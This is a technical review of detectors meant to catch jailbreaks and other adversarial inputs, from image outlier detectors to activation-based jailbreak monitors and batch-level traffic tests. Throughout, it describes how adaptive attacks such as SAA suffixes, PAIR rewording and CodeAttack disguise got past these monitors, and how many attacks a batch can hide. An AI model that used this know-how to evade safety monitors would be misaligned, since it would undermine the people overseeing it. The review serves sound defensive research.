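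The two Mahalanobis detectors are the most similar to the one Hua and colleagues fitted to LLaVA's activations. Both did badly under attack despite scoring about 0.99 on unaltered images.

### Detectors with a guarantee

Some defenders responded by proving that their detectors could withstand small changes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD, one of the detectors in the table. GOOD trains a classifier to have low confidence on outliers and on every image within a fixed distance of them.

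There are too many such images to check one by one, so GOOD calculates limits on what the network can output. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is 0.5, *y* is 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The largest possible result is 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1, and the smallest is 2(0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5. GOOD uses these limits to calculate limits for the next layer, and continues through the network until it has an upper limit on the classifier's confidence. If this limit is low enough for the detector to flag the image, no change within the permitted distance can evade the detector.

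GOOD's guarantee is a much stronger result than surviving a particular attack, since a better attack might succeed, but it doesn't cover images farther away. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, GOOD's AUROC was 0.714 after small pixel changes and about chance (0.515) on generated house numbers. The guarantee is also a limit on the classifier's confidence, so it helps only when that limit is below the detector's threshold.

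GOOD's developers reported that it was about as accurate on ordinary images as a normally trained classifier. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) disputes this and reports that GOOD lost both accuracy and the ability to detect unaltered outliers. It presents a successor, ProoD, which keeps the guarantee, is about as accurate as ordinary outlier exposure, and detects unaltered outliers similarly well or slightly worse. Certification therefore does not require the loss of performance that GOOD suffered.

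Both methods train on outliers, and ProoD's developers acknowledge that it needs a suitable collection of them. They also note that it protects only against changes to outliers, so an attacker could still alter an ordinary image to make the classifier mislabel it.

### Training on attacked outliers

Another approach is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from inputs that an attacker has altered. Sehwag and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for outliers and trained it on altered versions of 5,000 ImageNet images. An attacker's success rate at getting altered ImageNet images accepted as a chosen CIFAR-10 class fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The improvement carried over to some outlier datasets not used in training.

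*RODEO*, by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), compares adversarial training with and without outliers. The next table gives its results for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over several collections of outliers. The attacker altered ordinary images to look like outliers and outliers to look like ordinary images, and could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Detector | Outliers used in training | Unaltered AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
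|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | None | 0.805 | 0.189 |
| ALOE | A fixed image collection | 0.978 | 0.050 |
| ATOM | Informative images from a fixed collection | 0.827 | 0.244 |
| ATD | A fixed image collection | 0.943 | 0.691 |
| RODEO | Generated images | 0.932 | 0.695 |

Adversarial training without outliers reached only 0.189 under attack. In a separate test by Yoon and colleagues, ordinary outlier exposure, which uses outliers without adversarial training, had an AUROC of 0.566 after small changes to the inputs. The two best detectors in this table use both outliers and adversarial training, but the results for ALOE and ATOM, which also use both, show that the combination is not enough.

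ATOM's results also show how much robustness scores depend on the attack. It scored 0.992 after small pixel changes in Yoon and colleagues' test, but 0.244 in Mirzaei and colleagues' test. The two tests used different outliers and different attacks. Yoon and colleagues' attacker could see only the detector's score, while Mirzaei and colleagues used an attack with 1,000 steps and altered both kinds of image.

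RODEO generates its own outliers. Given the name of a normal class, such as "screw", it finds related terms such as "nail" and "broken screw". An image generator then alters photographs of screws to match those terms, and a filter removes any results that still look like normal screws. The method relies on two networks trained on huge collections of other images, and it requires that someone can name the normal class.

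The choice of outliers strongly affects a detector's performance. Mirzaei and colleagues compared several sources of outliers on six datasets, using a different task in which the detector usually learned one class of images and had to reject the others. Random noise gave an average AUROC of 0.548 on unaltered images and 0.071 under attack. ImageNet photographs gave 0.766 and 0.365, and RODEO's generated images gave 0.851 and 0.656.

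They explain part of this with a simple model. Suppose benign inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and real attacks follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the best boundary is at 2. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.5 towards the benign side gets 6.7% of attacks past it. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the same attacker gets 30.9% past it.

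If the training outliers all lie in one direction, the detector also misses attacks from the opposite side, because it learns only a flat boundary on the side where the outliers are. Outliers spread evenly in every direction produce a spherical boundary around the benign data, which catches attacks from any direction. But a detector trained only on benign data would also learn a spherical boundary in this example. The model therefore explains why training outliers should be varied, but not why a detector needs them at all. The experiments provide stronger evidence that detectors need outliers.

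On the one-class task, Mirzaei and colleagues also tested detectors designed for robustness without outlier exposure. The best of these, PrincipaLS, had an average AUROC over eleven datasets of 0.684 on unaltered images and 0.317 under attack, compared with 0.837 and 0.635 for RODEO. PatchCore, which compares image features with a stored set of normal ones and has no special protection against attacks, fell from 0.802 to 0.023. PrincipaLS still scored 0.764 under attack on handwritten digits, so some robustness is possible without training on outliers when normal inputs are simple.

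The best defences in these tests thus gained their robustness by giving up benign-only training. Even then, RODEO's average score under attack was not far above chance, and its score was below 0.5 on two of the eleven datasets. A jailbreak detector that took the same approach would have to train on harmful requests close to benign ones, including altered versions, and would lose the advantage of needing no attack examples.

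### How a jailbreaker's constraints differ

Image attackers can usually make only small changes to an image. Sehwag and colleagues explain that this limit partly represents the content that the attacker wants to preserve. Within the limit, the image only has to get the desired response from the classifier and the detector. It doesn't have to run on a computer or obtain usable information.

A jailbreaker has no such budget. They can replace every word of a request, change its language or present it as fiction, and the jailbreak still succeeds if it gets the harmful answer. This is a large advantage over an image attacker, but the prompt must still lead a model to give a useful answer, and the jailbreaker must choose from a fixed set of tokens instead of slightly adjusting each pixel value. Because some of these differences help the jailbreaker and others hinder them, ODIN's 97.4% miss rate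 can't serve as an estimate for jailbreak detectors.

Guarantees like GOOD's transfer poorly for the same reason. They cover every input within a short distance of a known outlier, but an attacker who rewrites a request may move its activations much farther. Yoon and colleagues' generated images are a better comparison, because they can differ from any known house number in many ways at once while still showing a house number. On those images, the detectors hardened against small pixel changes lost their advantage.

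The intrusion-detection cases are closer to jailbreak detection in another way, because those attackers could also rewrite an attack freely as long as it still worked. Both pH and PAYL failed because rewriting could change what the detector measured without removing the harmful effect. Both were also trained only on benign data, and an attacker could approximate their model of normal activity from ordinary data.

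But an activation detector may have more information about the attack than PAYL did. PAYL inspected the attack while it was disguised, and couldn't observe the target computer removing the disguise later. A language model has to work out what a disguised request means, and it does so in activations that the detector can read. This is a good reason to expect activations to be harder to imitate than byte frequencies, although benign-only training doesn't ensure that the detector's score depends on the relevant activations.

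Attackers could imitate normal byte frequencies mostly by counting bytes, but no simple calculation gives them a prompt with chosen activations. They may have to search for one, and may have to accept a less useful answer, as Wagner and Soto accepted a hidden account instead of an interactive session. A fair test of a jailbreak detector therefore has to check the answers as well as the anomaly scores, because the defender still succeeds when a prompt passes the detector but gets a useless reply.

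## Adaptive attackers against detectors on language-model activations

Two activation detectors published in 2026 resisted adaptive attackers fairly well, but both were trained on plainly harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Detectors trained only on benign activations did much worse.

### Detectors fitted only to benign inputs

Derya and Sunar report that in 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues evaded detectors fitted to the raw activations of benign inputs and still got harmful answers.

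A more recent benign-only detector failed against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In some of the paper's models, a typical prompt activates about 100 of 16,384 features. The detector groups safe prompts with similar features into clusters, and a new prompt's anomaly score is its distance from the nearest cluster's centre.

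The distance counts only the features that safe prompts activate most often. This makes the benign distribution much easier to model. On Llama-3-8B, the detector ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a supervised linear probe. But the detector may miss some attacks because it ignores features that jailbreaks activate and safe prompts almost never do.

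Chen and colleagues then tested the detector on SAA, a suffix attack. Their attacker had full access to the model but did not account for the detector. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 on Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of the prompts on either model. With a sample of 50, the true detection rate on each model could be as high as about 7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the attacker acting after the defender has committed to a rule. They claim no robustness against attackers who know about the detector. But this attacker did not adapt to the rule, so the prompts landed in the accepted region by accident. The failure therefore counts against the second premise, that successful jailbreaks produce activations atypical of benign inputs, as well as the third.

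### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after breaking an earlier detector, JBShield. RTV measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the model's refusal direction, which at each layer is the average activation of harmful prompts minus the average activation of harmless ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. RTV computes it at the last five token positions in three layers of Llama-3-8B, so each prompt becomes a list of 15 numbers.

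RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance from this list to a cluster of 100 harmless prompts and to a cluster of 100 plainly harmful ones. The anomaly score is the smaller distance:

s(x) = min(d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x))

The threshold in the main tests was about 4.7. A prompt at a distance of 9 from the harmless cluster and 3 from the harmful one would score 3, so RTV would accept it. The model itself refuses most plainly harmful requests like this one, and RTV is meant to catch prompts that fit neither group.

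A benign-only detector couldn't work this way because it would have no harmful prompts to compute a refusal direction from. RTV is attack-free, but Derya and Sunar chose its features after studying prompts from their own attack on JBShield. Those prompts had similarities close to zero, which fell between the values for harmless and harmful prompts.

Unsurprisingly, then, RTV caught all 164 prompts from that attack at a target false-positive rate of 5%. At 1%, it caught 133 of them, or 81%. Its performance on nine other published attacks, with 50 prompts from each, is a better test. At the 5% target, RTV caught every prompt from five of them and 96% from a sixth. It caught 88% of prompts from GCG, another suffix attack, and 72% from AutoDAN.

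RTV did worst on PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. RTV caught 29 of 50 PAIR prompts (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 72%). Derya and Sunar say these prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones, and they consider this a problem for any detector that reads activations.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the 15 features, the clusters and the threshold. An attempt counted as a success if RTV did not flag the prompt and an automated judge rated the model's answer unsafe. The most successful attacker succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% interval about 3% to 14%). Another fully informed attacker succeeded on 4 of 100, but the difference is too small to show that either was stronger. The attack on JBShield had reached a 53.4% success rate in its best configuration, with about a thirteenth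 of the search effort.

The 7% applies to attackers who can add text to a request but can't reword it. Real attackers can reword requests, and RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts even though PAIR isn't designed to evade RTV. If more than one in six of the missed prompts produced a harmful answer, PAIR would succeed more often than the strongest adaptive attacker in the test.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

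Zhang and colleagues built the trajectory detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, published in June 2026, and Tehabsim and colleagues later retested it. At every layer, it records the average rank of the nearest harmless reference prompts, which rises when plainly harmful reference prompts are closer.

Each prompt becomes a list of average ranks, one per layer. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary prompts to have low ranks throughout. They expect a jailbreak to be closer to harmful references in some layers and to drift towards harmless ones later, because it contains a harmful request that the model ends up answering. They fit an isolation forest only to the lists for benign prompts, and it flags unusual lists.

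Using ranks makes the detector insensitive to the scale of the activations, since doubling every distance at a layer doesn't change their order. It also makes evasion harder to plan, because a small change in the activations may leave every rank unchanged, which gives an attacker little guidance about which changes help.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector and four others against attacks tailored to each one. The attackers had full access to both the model and the detector. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts. The table shows the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer, the share the detector caught, and the joint success rate they calculated from the two. HSF is a small classifier that reads the model's last layer.

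| Detector | Llama-2: harmful answers | Llama-2: caught | Llama-2: joint success | Vicuna: harmful answers | Vicuna: caught | Vicuna: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 0.78 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 0.62 | 92% | 0% | 0.92 |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 0.48 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 0.50 | 81% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 72% | 76% | 0.17 | 88% | 85% | 0.13 |

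Joint success against the other four detectors averaged 0.60 on Llama-2 and 0.88 on Vicuna. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics did far better than any of them, although its own figures are less certain than they look.

The joint success rate here is the product of two separate rates. On Llama-2, 72% of prompts drew a harmful answer and the detector missed 24%, which gives 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17. This calculation is right only if the two outcomes are independent. The true rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the prompts the detector missed drew a harmful answer, to 0.24, if all of them did. Derya and Sunar avoided this problem by counting the prompts that both drew a harmful answer and evaded the detector.

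The sample may also have been small. Zhang and colleagues describe a test set with 500 attack prompts, but the 76% detection rate on Llama-2 comes from a series of nine tests whose detection rates all match multiples of 1/21 rounded to two decimals, as they would if each test used 21 prompts. If the detector caught 16 of 21, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 53% to 92%.

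The threshold also makes the detector look better than it would in practice. It was set on curated benign prompts, and thresholds set this way produced far too many false alarms on real users' requests. At stricter thresholds, the detector misses many attacks, even fixed ones. It caught 93% of GCG prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, but 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

### Jailbreaks that look more benign than benign prompts

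Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might defeat their detector by keeping a jailbreak's activations close to benign ones throughout the model. A published attack, SAA, already seems to come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the detector missed most SAA prompts on the two Llama models and caught only 2.6% of them on Vicuna at the same 5% target. On Mistral, it caught all of them with the random seed from the published code, but the median detection rate over 50 seeds was only about 30%.

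On the three models where detection was poor, fewer harmful references ranked ahead of the harmless neighbours for SAA prompts than for ordinary benign prompts, so the SAA prompts looked more benign by the detector's measure. The isolation forest flags unusual lists of ranks, and a list of very low ranks may not be unusual.

The next table compares how well several detectors caught SAA on Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the research groups used different prompts and thresholds.

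| Detector | What it learns from | SAA prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | Harmless prompts | 0 of 50 |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Harmless and plainly harmful prompts | 1 of 500 |
| RTV | Harmless and plainly harmful prompts | 50 of 50 |
| Perplexity filter | Ordinary text | 500 of 500 |

The two attack-free detectors got opposite results, so training on harmful prompts isn't enough. RTV may have done better because it measures refusal directly, and SAA works by suppressing refusal. The perplexity filter measures normality by the probability of the text rather than by activations, and it caught every SAA prompt even at a 1% target. Evading both kinds of detector would be harder for a suffix attack than for a fluent one like PAIR, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag.

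### Does looking harmless conflict with getting an answer?

Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate of adaptive attacks on RTV to the conflict they had hypothesised between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. If these aims did conflict, that would be a good reason to believe the third premise, at least for this detector.

The refusal direction runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, so harmful prompts should generally be further along it. The model tends to refuse prompts at the harmful end and answer those at the harmless end. Moving a harmful prompt's activation far enough back for the model to answer should therefore also make it look more harmless.

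Derya and Sunar report mostly positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, the opposite of what their definition implies. This reversal seems to explain the supposed conflict. Whichever sign is correct, the model answers the harmless prompts. The prompts from the attack on JBShield fell between the harmless and harmful groups, as expected if they had moved only part of the way towards the harmless group.

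A second explanation from the same paper is more convincing. The attacker must match 15 numbers at once, and controlling one layer gives only limited control over later ones. At layer 18, the prompts from the attack on JBShield fell between the two groups, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful group. This would make evasion difficult, but it would not make the two aims incompatible.

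The evidence for this explanation is limited. Layer 18 alone caught 160 of the 164 prompts from that attack, so the other two layers added little against a fixed attack. The adaptive attackers faced the full version of RTV, so their results don't show how much each layer contributed.

The adaptive results don't show a conflict between evading RTV and getting an answer either. About 95% of attempts got past the model's refusals, and so did all 11 prompts that evaded RTV. Derya and Sunar reasonably conclude that evading RTV was the harder task. But if evasion interfered with getting an answer, the model should have refused some of those 11. The sample is too small to rule out a conflict, since there would be a 57% chance of no refusals among 11 prompts even if the two outcomes were unrelated.

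Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of a trade-off between evading the detector and drawing harmful answers. They tried 27 versions of their attack on Llama-2. In the version that evaded detection most often, the detector missed 71% of prompts, but only 21% of prompts drew harmful answers. In the version that drew the most harmful answers, 75% of prompts drew them, but the detector missed only 25%. Joint success never exceeded 0.19 in any version. However, the two rates showed no clear relation within the group of nine versions that includes the one in the table, so the trade-off may depend on how the attacker searches.

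Other measurements suggest that a jailbreak can suppress refusal and look harmless at the same time. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, distinguish a model's refusal direction from a separate harmfulness direction, which reflects whether it recognises a request as harmful. They measured successful prompts from three published attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

- DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact.
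- PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated refusal.
- CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, suppressed both signals, and its prompts clustered closely with benign ones.

*HARC*'s result for CodeAttack shows that low refusal and a harmless appearance don't always conflict, although CodeAttack's prompts might still stand out in directions that Chua and colleagues didn't measure. The finding for PAIR suggests another way for a jailbreak to pass RTV. A prompt that activates refusal may resemble a plainly harmful request, which RTV accepts on the assumption that the model will refuse it.

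An earlier paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found that several kinds of successful jailbreak substantially weaken the harmfulness signal by the end of the prompt. A detector that reads only the prompt may therefore be checking for harm where the signal is weakest.

The signal came back once the model started to answer. Chua and colleagues found that activations during replies to DAN and PAIR resembled those during other harmful replies. The signal was weaker for CodeAttack, but activations during those replies still differed from those during benign ones. A successful jailbreak can't match a benign prompt's activations everywhere, and these measurements suggest that the difference may be easier to find in the reply. RTV and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics use only activations from the prompt, so they don't use this evidence.

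### How much a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that a particular search didn't find a prompt that evades the detector. Results can vary widely with the details of the search. When Derya and Sunar tried one detector-aware attack on JBShield with six settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 50%, so JBShield would have looked robust if they had tried only the least effective settings.

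The setting used against RTV in the full test was the one that performed best of five on 20 pilot prompts. At a success rate of 4%, 20 prompts would produce an average of 0.8 successes, so the pilot could barely distinguish a good setting from a bad one.

More computing time might not have helped much, though. The strongest attacker's successful searches took 181 steps on average, while its average over all requests was about 515, out of a maximum of 600. Derya and Sunar infer that a few requests are easy because their activations are already close to those of harmless requests. But an attacker who could reword a difficult request might be able to make it easy.

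The attackers that Zhang and colleagues tested were limited in a different way. Ranks change in jumps, so the attackers couldn't follow gradual improvements in the detector's actual score and had to use approximations of it. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which concerns attacks on classifiers, warns that a defence can appear robust when an attack can't optimise through it. The 76% and 85% detection rates may therefore partly depend on how good the approximations were. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their detector captures a deeper geometric difference between benign prompts and jailbreaks, but the SAA results make that hard to accept as a general claim.

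The threshold can decide whether a supervised probe detects an adaptive attack. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an informed attacker cut a probe's detection rate from 100% to zero and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95%. The same probe would have caught all of those prompts if its threshold had been set to flag 1% of benign inputs, because the attack lowered their scores below the original threshold but not into the benign range. The 1% threshold may still be unsafe, since an attacker who knew about it could aim for a lower score.

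Evasion can also be specific to one detector. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a probe that detects prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. At a 5% false-positive rate, an informed attacker reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 48%. A separate text classifier detected fewer attacks to begin with, but its detection rate on the same attacks fell only from 62.5% to 60%. Using both would help against an attacker who knew about only one of them, but this test didn't measure whether an attacker who knew about both could evade them together.

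Another reason for caution is that these experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024. Derya and Sunar ran all of theirs on Llama-3-8B, and Zhang and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. A more capable model might help the detector by representing a disguised request more clearly, but it might also help the attacker by understanding more kinds of disguise.

Some of the uncertainty favours the defender. Both groups measured whether answers were harmful, but not how useful they would be to someone trying to do harm. Automated judges can also count too many attacks as successful, as the earlier audit of 40 replies found. If evading a detector also makes the answers worse, the weaker version of the third premise could hold even where the attacks count as successful. Testing that would require comparing the quality of answers with and without the detector.

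## Requests that look ordinary singly but not together

The detectors described so far judge one request at a time, so an attacker who asks only what a chemistry student might ask can pass all of them. But an unusual increase in the number of these questions a service receives is evidence that something has changed, even if no single question is suspicious.

Suppose 1% of benign requests are about chemistry. A batch of 1,000 benign requests then contains about 10 chemistry questions on average, and only about 0.15% of batches contain more than 20. If attackers' chemistry questions make up another 2% of each batch, the average rises to about 30, and about 96% of batches contain more than 20. A benign-only detector that scores single requests has no basis for flagging chemistry over any other equally common topic, but the count across a batch can show the excess.

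Checking a batch in this way is a two-sample test, which measures whether two sets of data, here a benign reference set and the latest traffic, could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign *batches* it flags, so at a 5% rate, a service that tests one batch a day would have one false alarm every 20 days on average.

### A simple test

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* is a good example of such a test. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for customers who query a language model in order to copy it. It turns each query into a vector and compares an incoming batch with benign ones using the maximum mean discrepancy:

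MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The detector measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, as in the one-class support vector machine. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. To set the threshold, the detector compares many pairs of benign batches and records how large the total gets by chance. It needs no attack examples, and the same calculation would work on activations.

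Benign traffic dilutes the signal. If a fraction π of the batch is attacks, the expected MMD² is π² times its value for a batch made up entirely of attacks. At π = 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of that value.

### How many attacks a batch can hide

A better test can't escape this dilution altogether. Let *P* and *Q* again be the distributions of benign requests and attacks. If each request has a probability π of being an attack, the traffic follows the mixture M = (1 − π)P + πQ. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the attacks are from benign requests:

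χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (q − p)²/p

The divergence is zero if attackers send exactly what benign users send. If they choose at random from topics that make up half of benign traffic, *q* is 2*p* for those topics and zero for the rest, and the divergence is 1. If they ask only about a topic that makes up 1% of benign traffic, the divergence is 99.

Two standard inequalities, both in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), limit the total variation distance between a batch of *n* attacked requests and a batch of *n* benign ones. The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* with natural logarithms and assumes that requests are independent:

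1. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(D/2), where *D* is the divergence between whole batches.
2. For independent requests, *D* for the batch is *n* times the divergence for one request, D(M‖P).
3. D(M‖P) is at most log(1 + χ²(M‖P)), which is at most χ²(M‖P).
4. The mixture differs from *P* by π(q − p), so χ²(M‖P) = π²χ²(Q‖P).

Putting these together gives

TV ≤ √(nπ²χ²/2)

As with single requests, a test's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance. Equivalently, the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − TV (Cai and Wu, 2012, *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*).

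With π = 1% and χ² = 1, the bound is about 0.22 for a batch of 1,000 requests, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.78. The bound reaches 1 at n = 20,000, and from there on it no longer limits the error rates. Attacks in larger batches may still be hard to detect, because the bound can only rule detection out. The next table compares the bound with the best possible test when attackers choose from half of benign topics. That test counts the requests on those topics, so the defender must know which half the attackers are using.

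| Requests in batch | Attacks among them | Bound on detection at 5% false positives | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 27% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 76% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 200 | No limit | 41% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | No limit | 94% |

The test becomes reliable only after attackers have sent about 1,000 requests. It still does much better than any detector that judges these requests one at a time, which could catch at most 2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

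The bound is easier to interpret in terms of the number of attacks, *K* = nπ:

TV ≤ K√(χ²/2n)

An attacker who wants to send ten times as many requests has to spread them over a hundred times as much traffic to stay equally well hidden. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and χ² is 1. An attacker who sends 10 a day raises the chance of an alarm that day by at most 0.7 percentage points. If the defender pools a year of traffic, the limit is about 14 points. If the attacker sends 1,000 a day, the limit for a single day is 71 points. Batch tests are therefore unlikely to detect a patient attacker who needs only a few answers.

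An attacker who needs many attempts is in a worse position. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds jailbreaks for closed models by making many queries. The attack's developers recommend batch-level defences against it. The queries in such a search are probably similar to one another, which would make χ² large as well as *K*.

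Repetition can also reveal attackers, which the bound doesn't cover. An attacker might pick one benign prompt at random and send it 1,000 times. Each copy, taken alone, follows the benign distribution, so χ² is zero. But the copies aren't independent, and a simple search for duplicates would find them.

The defender can also raise π by testing each account separately. If an account sends only attacks, π is 100%, and with χ² = 1 the bound stops applying at two requests. If benign requests were independent, ten in a row would all fall in a given half of benign topics only once in 1,024 times. But a programmer may ask only about programming for weeks, so the test has to compare each account with whole benign accounts. Comparing it with shuffled requests from many accounts would make specialists look like attackers.

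### Learning where to look

The counting test above needs to know which topics attackers favour. A defender with only benign data doesn't know this, but can estimate it from the batch. In terms of the benign density *f* and the attack density *g*, the density of the batch divided by the density of the reference is

1 − π + π·g/f

This number rises with *g*/*f*, so it ranks requests in the same order as the Neyman–Pearson ratio. The incoming traffic provides the missing information about *g*, but the signal is weak. At π = 1%, the number is only 1.01 where attacks are twice as dense as benign requests, and 1.99 where they are 100 times as dense.

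Tests that compare averages tend to miss rare attacks. Cai and Wu discuss a model in which benign scores follow a standard Gaussian and a few attacks have a higher mean. When far fewer than √*n* of *n* requests are attacks, most tests based on averages and similar summaries have no power. Other tests can still work if the attacks are shifted far enough. For 10 attacks among 10,000 requests, the minimum shift is about 2.1 standard deviations in theory, while a single attack would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations from the benign mean to stand out on its own. The theory is exact only for very large samples, so these figures are rough.

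Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe a test called SPARKER that learns where to look. It fits a function *r*(*x*) to the logarithm of the ratio between batch and reference, using a handful of Gaussian bumps. The bumps start wide and gradually narrow, and settle where the batch and the reference disagree. The test statistic is

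t = 2 [Σ r(x) over the batch − w Σ (e^r(x) − 1) over the reference]

where *w* corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. A function this flexible will find some difference between any two samples, so SPARKER repeats the whole procedure on anomaly-free batches (300 in the main comparison) and checks whether the new *t* is unusually large.

In one test, Grosso and colleagues mixed AI-written lines into samples of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. With 5% AI-written lines and a 5% false-positive rate, SPARKER detected the mixture almost every time, at least five times as often as the other methods they tried. Two of SPARKER's bumps ended up on groups of lines with the same opening words. One of these openings also occurs in Dante, so a single line that began with it might look normal, but the AI used it far more often than Dante did. In another test, with images and only 1% anomalies,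 SPARKER's detection rate was 46%, while methods designed to find individual outliers stayed below 20%.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies an adaptive test to a language model's activations. The test needs only an attack-free reference. On a dataset called llama3-jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also returns the features that distinguish the batch from the reference, which the operator can use to start an investigation. The practical benefit depends heavily on π, the fraction of attacks in the batch, because detection quickly gets harder as π falls.

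In the features, the jailbreaks formed two groups in nearly perpendicular directions: scaffolded prompts, which wrap the request in additional material, and direct ones. This contradicts the idea that a single refusal direction explains jailbreaks and fits *HARC*'s finding that refusal and harmfulness have separate directions. A detector that measures only one group's direction could easily miss the other group.

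The same two groups also appear in benign data, which suggests the directions reflect how people write prompts at least as much as whether the prompts are harmful. If so, a popular new app that wraps its users' questions in a long template could shift the traffic in the same direction as many scaffolded jailbreaks would. The operator would have to read some of the flagged requests to tell which had happened.

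### Recognising a new source of attacks

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) uses recent requests for a different purpose. Its method takes a stream of attack prompts and tests whether they come from an attack method the defender already knows. The reference data are therefore known attacks, and the method doesn't distinguish attacks from benign traffic.

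The detector, Persist-3, reduces each activation to at most 32 numbers and measures its Mahalanobis distance from each known source. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which is small if the prompt is unusual for that source. For each source, it then averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. It keeps only the smallest average, because prompts from one known source will usually look unusual for another. Persist-3 raises an alarm if the smallest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, so each decision depends on the last 12 prompts.

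For prompts from a known source, the average of −log *p* against that source should be about 1. The threshold in the main experiment was 2.556, and the average exceeds it only if the geometric mean of the ten p-values is below about 0.078. This must be true for every known source.

The guarantees assume that prompts are independent, that attackers stay with one source for at least 12 prompts at a time, and that the calibration prompts are representative of their sources. Under these assumptions, the chance of detecting a sufficiently different source approaches 100% exponentially fast as the window grows. However, Qian and colleagues prove that no detector based on these p-values can recognise a new source whose p-values have the same distribution as those of a known source.

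They tested the method on four models and eleven kinds of attack, treating each kind in turn as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown attack halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%). SR-DKW, a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the unknown attack was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven attacks.

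Qian and colleagues then added both methods to existing defences on Llama-2. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. For Prompt Guard 2, another guardrail, the corresponding figures were 30.4%, 37.4% and 40.0%. These gains are useful, but they assume that stricter review always prevents the harmful answer. After an alarm, the system also sends every later prompt in the stream for review. That is reasonable for a stream of attacks, but it would affect every user if the stream were a service's whole traffic.

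The same mathematics could in principle work with known kinds of *benign* traffic as the reference. But if one request in 1,000 is an attack, about 99% of 12-request windows will contain no attacks. The method would make more sense for a single account, or for prompts that another detector has already flagged.

### Ordinary changes in traffic

Benign traffic also changes without any attack. In the half-of-topics example, the test with 100,000 requests detects a rise from 50% to 50.5% in the share of requests on certain topics. It would raise the same alarm if the rise came from students asking more questions on those topics after the school holidays.

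*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) identifies a general weakness of tests for changes in data, which is that they can raise alarms over minor, harmless differences. It proposes testing instead whether the new data contain substantively more outliers than the reference data. This would reduce false alarms from many kinds of drift, but it would also miss attackers whose requests are individually typical, because they add no outliers.

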